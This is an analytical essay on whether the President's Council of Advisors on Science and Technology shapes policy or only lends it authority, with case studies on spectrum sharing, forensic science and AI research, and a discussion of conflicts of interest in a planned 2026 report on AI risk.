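Legitimation can be honest, since a president who has made a sound decision has good reason to point out that scientists agree. It becomes misleading when the experts' names lead people to believe, wrongly, that someone examined the decision.

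One report can both shape a policy and lend it authority. Suppose a council persuades a president to add an audit requirement to an order he already planned to sign. The council has changed only one clause, but he can then cite it in defending the whole order, including parts its members never discussed.

Governments often want research for the authority it lends. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Christina Boswell (2009) compared how the British Home Office, Germany's migration office and the European Commission used research on immigration. She found that these bodies often valued research less for solving problems than for showing that they were competent or for backing a position they had already taken.

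### Four tests

Outsiders can rarely see why a president decided something, but they can check four things:

- Did the advice come before the decision? Later advice can only affect how officials carry the decision out.
- Do the advisers' terms, numbers or proposals reappear in the official text?
- Did following the advice cost the president anything, such as an ally's support or a policy he preferred?
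- Did anyone record dissent? Visible disagreement suggests that the members were doing more than approving a finished draft.

None of these is conclusive. Matching wording is especially hard to interpret with PCAST because the president's science adviser co-chairs it, so the council may have got a phrase from the White House.

### Sharing the airwaves, 2012–2015

Federal agencies control much of the radio spectrum, for uses such as Navy radar, and mobile companies wanted more of it. The government usually moved an agency to other frequencies and auctioned the ones it left. In July 2012 PCAST advised President Obama that this had become too slow and expensive and that sharing should be the norm. It recommended finding 1,000 megahertz of federal spectrum to share, setting up a White House team to oversee the work, and creating an artificial currency to reward agencies that used less spectrum.

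Eleven months later, on June 14, 2013, Obama signed a memorandum that told agencies to speed up spectrum sharing and created a Spectrum Policy Team much like the one PCAST had proposed. He asked for ideas on incentives but did not adopt PCAST's proposed spectrum currency or its 1,000-megahertz goal.

The clearest match in wording between PCAST's advice and policy is in an FCC regulation. PCAST had proposed three levels of access to radio frequencies: federal users first, then registered users with some protection from interference, then anyone else when the frequencies were free. It called the lowest level "General Authorized Access," and the FCC kept that name when it adopted a three-level system in 2015 for a band used by Navy radars. Commerce Department officials had already identified most of the band in 2010, so PCAST influenced how companies could use it more than which frequencies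 they got.

The advice also went against the wishes of large mobile carriers, which preferred exclusive licenses, and of Congress, which in February 2012 had told the NTIA to choose clearing over sharing wherever feasible. Of the PCAST reports discussed here, this one has the best claim to have influenced the drafting of a president's policy.

The advice also served the employers of two council members, though that alone doesn't make it bad advice. Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft sat on the council, and both companies wanted more spectrum that devices could use without an exclusive license.

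### Forensic science, 2016

In 2015 Obama asked PCAST what else scientists could do to make forensic evidence reliable. The council's report, published on September 20, 2016, covered methods that match fingerprints, bite marks, the marks a gun leaves on a bullet and other samples to a source. PCAST accepted a method as valid only if researchers had tested examiners on samples with known answers and measured how often they were wrong.

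DNA from a single person passed easily. Fingerprints also passed, but with a higher error rate than many jurors would expect, and bite marks failed. The council found only one properly designed study of whether examiners can link fired ammunition to a gun. It tested cartridge cases, the metal shells left after a shot, and about 1 in 66 of the examiners' conclusions about shells from different guns was a false match.

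PCAST urged the attorney general to keep prosecutors from relying on methods that did not meet its scientific standards. Loretta Lynch, the attorney general, declined, saying that existing legal standards rested on sound science and that the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on what evidence courts should admit. Accepting them would have weakened pending cases and invited appeals from people already in prison. Obama, who had four months left in office, did not overrule her. In January 2021 the department published a rebuttal of PCAST's report.

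The report had more influence on judges. Defense lawyers cited it, and some courts limited what firearms examiners could tell a jury. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court discussed it at length before ruling 4–3 that an examiner should not have testified that bullets came from the defendant's gun. PCAST had also asked the federal judiciary to give judges guidance on forensic evidence. Under a note to the federal rules of evidence, in force since December 2023, forensic experts should not claim certainty when their method is subjective.

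The officials PCAST was advising rejected its main recommendation, but the report still affected the law because it was public and gave reasons that other people could check. Private advice reaches only the officials being advised.

### AI in research, 2024

Biden's order 14110 asked PCAST for a report on using AI in research, so the report cannot have shaped the order. The council met Biden in September 2023, a month before he signed it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research*. Members may have influenced him then, but there is no public text of that conversation to compare with the order.

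The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene presented the working group's conclusions on April 23, 2024. The group wanted more collaborative AI research, experiments with new ways of organizing scientific projects, and wider access to computing and federal data. It also wanted federally funded researchers to provide plans for using AI responsibly. Its most expensive request was for Congress to fully fund the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data.

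That idea was not new either. Biden's order had already started a pilot, which Tao said was running on donated resources. In January 2023, a federal task force had estimated that the full program would cost $2.6 billion over six years. PCAST was adding scientists' support to a program the administration had already chosen, but Congress still needed persuading. The bill to make the program permanent expired when the session ended in January 2025.

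The report does better on dissent. The council's minutes, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), show that Tao hoped AI would one day predict room-temperature superconductors. Later in the session, Greene said nobody in her specialty believed DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials. Another member, William Press, called today's AI tools "ethically neutral," while colleagues worried that training could favor some groups over others.

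These were remarks, not formal dissents, but they show where the experts were unsure. The minutes also record William Dally of Nvidia calling immediate funding for the program critical. Nvidia sells the kind of chips that such a program buys, and readers could take that into account.

### The phone call of May 2026

PCAST published no report on the testing order that David Sacks, its co-chair, reportedly talked Trump out of signing on May 21, 2026.

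| Advice | Before the decision? | Reappears in the text? | Cost to the president | Dissent on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum report, 2012 | Yes, by 11 months | Partly in the memorandum, clearly in FCC rules | Opposition from carriers; Congress preferred clearing | None in the report |
| Forensics report, 2016 | Yes | Not in Justice Department policy; later in court opinions | None, because the department refused | None in the report |
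| AI research report, 2024 | No, for order 14110 | It mostly endorsed existing plans | Little | Remarks in public minutes |
| Sacks's call, 2026 | Yes, by hours | Perhaps in the shorter testing window | A canceled ceremony and a public dispute | Only from anonymous officials |

The call had a bigger immediate effect than anything the current council is known to have done. But it is poor evidence that PCAST is powerful, because Sacks would probably have reached Trump without his seat on the council. He also did not need to persuade the other members or answer objections in public, and an adviser with such direct access has little reason to spend months on a report.

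The call could not legitimize the cancellation. Trump had no expert finding to cite, so he had to defend the decision in his own words. A president who wants to show the public that independent people have looked at a question still needs something like a council report. Presidents can therefore take private advice when deciding and ask for a public report when they need support. One phone call, known mainly from unnamed officials, doesn't prove that Trump generally works this way.

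### Research on advisory committees

*The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff's book, is the best-known study of scientific advisers in American government. It compares disputes in which committees advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both agencies hoped that scientists would settle the facts and leave policy to officials. Jasanoff found that this division rarely held, because the disputes were often about where the facts stopped and policy began. Committees were most useful when they could negotiate that boundary with the agency and still have the result accepted as science.

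One of her cases was Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. The EPA proposed a ban in 1985 because Alar appeared to cause cancer, but dropped the plan after its scientific panel found the studies too weak. In 1989, after new studies, the agency decided to ban it. The panel may have been right about the early studies. But demanding stronger evidence before a ban means that people go on eating treated apples, and a toxicologist has no special authority to decide that they should. PCAST will face the same difficulty with AI, since few experiments can show how likely a catastrophe is.

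Politics can enter earlier, through appointments. Steven Balla and John Wright (2001), in *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied appointments to the EPA's drinking water council and which groups had endorsed the appointees. The appointments tended to reflect the interests that had been active when Congress debated the underlying law. A president who picks a council's members also helps determine what advice he will hear.

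Statistical studies of advisory committees mostly use the FDA's, because they vote in public on specific products. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) compared committee recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did. The FDA went against 22% of the recommendations, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee.

The agency and the committee had seen the same clinical data, so in the remaining 78% they could have reached the same answer separately. The agency also writes the committee's questions. A high rate of agreement could therefore mean that the advice shaped the decision or only lent it authority, and telling which requires reading the individual cases.

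### The AI risk report

On October 15, 2026, Trump's AI task force agreed to ask PCAST for a report on AI risk. Gold lists three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use applications"; and model control and accountability. Dual-use work, such as research on viruses, has both peaceful and harmful applications.

Sacks is the only author officials have named. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, told CNBC the next day that Sacks would lead a risk study, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). This is presumably the PCAST report, and officials do not appear to have announced a separate deadline for it. The task force's own report on the technology's risks and opportunities, described in AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), is due by February 12, 2027. To approve its report at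 a public meeting by then, PCAST would normally have to announce the meeting by January 28.

By early December, PCAST did not appear to have published a draft, a list of contributors or a meeting date. The task force has continued without it. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November 12 meeting at which Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, outlined progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Officials also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without legal consequences. On December 3, the task force agreed on dates for the accord's main promises, all before February.

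Officials are already making decisions on two of the report's three subjects. PCAST could still influence later versions of these standards, and biosecurity seems more open. But a report that arrives in February and endorses what the task force agreed in December would only lend authority to that agreement.

The people in charge have also taken positions on AI's dangers. In September, Trump called the fear that AI could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of public worry about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." The task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan.

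Anyone who knew enough to lead the study would have an opinion, so having one does not disqualify an author. Sacks's views also differ by subject, and he called the concerns about Mythos and cybersecurity legitimate. The risk is greater on model control, where a finding of serious danger would contradict both him and the president.

The council also put other goals ahead of risk. When Trump named its members in March, Michael Kratsios, the other chair, said it would focus on American workers and on keeping the country ahead (Garisto, 2026, *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*). Sacks emphasized winning in AI, according to Taylor.

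The report will have influenced policy if it proposes something the task force has not already accepted and Trump then adopts it. For example, PCAST could recommend a strict definition of an independent auditor, or publication of the audits. Either would lose the administration some goodwill among the companies.

### Can AI executives judge AI risk?

Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) is an early statement of the case against the council, from a group that tracks business influence on government. The argument that such a council cannot credibly judge AI risk can be set out in four premises:

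1. Most members would gain or lose money depending on how the government treats AI.
2. People with a stake in a question tend to lean toward the answer that suits them, even when they are sincere.
3. Outsiders cannot easily check a judgment about AI risk, so they have to rely on the judges.
4. Nothing in the council's membership or procedure makes up for the lean.

If all four are true, outsiders have little reason to believe the council when it says that a risk is small.

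The first premise is easy to support. Seven of the 13 outside members come from companies in AI, chips or large-scale computing. Marc Andreessen invests in AI, and Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run companies that stand to gain from data centers' demand for power, bringing the total to ten. R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026) found that DeWitte, his spouse and family trusts held 21,524,558 shares in his nuclear company, Oklo, worth about $981 million at the article's price of $45.58 a share. Even John Martinis, the only university scientist, co-founded a quantum computing company.

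Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) provides good evidence for the second premise. She examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members of FDA drug committees between 1997 and 2011. On average, members had about a 52% chance of voting for a drug company's product, but those with financial ties only to that company had a 63% chance. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no clear bias. Most PCAST executives resemble the members with ties to a single company, and their stakes are far larger.

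A study by Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) is more reassuring. They looked at 221 FDA committee meetings and found that excluding everyone with a declared conflict would not have changed which side had the majority in any of them. But only 28% of the participants had declared conflicts. At PCAST the figure would be 10 of 13, or 77%, so excluding them would leave three members to write the report.

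The third premise is true of some questions but not others. Anyone with the right skills can check whether a model found a flaw in a piece of software, but nobody can check whether models will stay under human control for the next five years. The government's testing center could supply some independent evidence, but its staff have been asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

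Defenders of the council mainly answer that these people know the most. They see models before the public does and know what safety work costs. A panel of outsiders could recommend tests that nobody can run, or miss a danger that every lab already knows about. The spectrum report supports this argument, since the council's technology executives understood the problem and the advice was useful.

That argument is weaker for this council. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models and have reported some of the most serious incidents, have nobody on it. Several of the executives on it sell chips, cloud services or electricity and have no special knowledge of how models misbehave. A council can also get information from companies without giving them votes. It can call their engineers as witnesses, ask for test results and let people with no stake write the conclusions.

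The other part of the reply is that disclosure and balance can correct for interest, but disclosure helps readers only if they know how much to discount the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid to get high guesses suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough. Executives writing a public report have reputations to protect, which the students in the experiment did not, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

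Balancing the executives with independent experts is a better remedy. Even if Trump doesn't fill the open seats with independent researchers, PCAST can put outside experts on the working group, as it did in 2016, when judges and law professors advised on the forensics report. A defender can add that the executives' interests already conflict, since Google and Meta compete and chipmakers don't want the same things as their customers. Those conflicts help when a rule would favor one company over another, but much less when the question is whether the industry needs strict rules, because nearly all the companies would bear the cost.

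The argument against the council is therefore strong when the finding is reassuring and hard to check, but weaker when members publish evidence that others can test or reach a conclusion that would cost them money. Even a call for regulation needs some scrutiny, since a large company can afford two audits a year more easily than a start-up can. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang would still be more convincing if they endorsed published audits, with penalties for failing them, than if they found that the accord they signed in September is enough.
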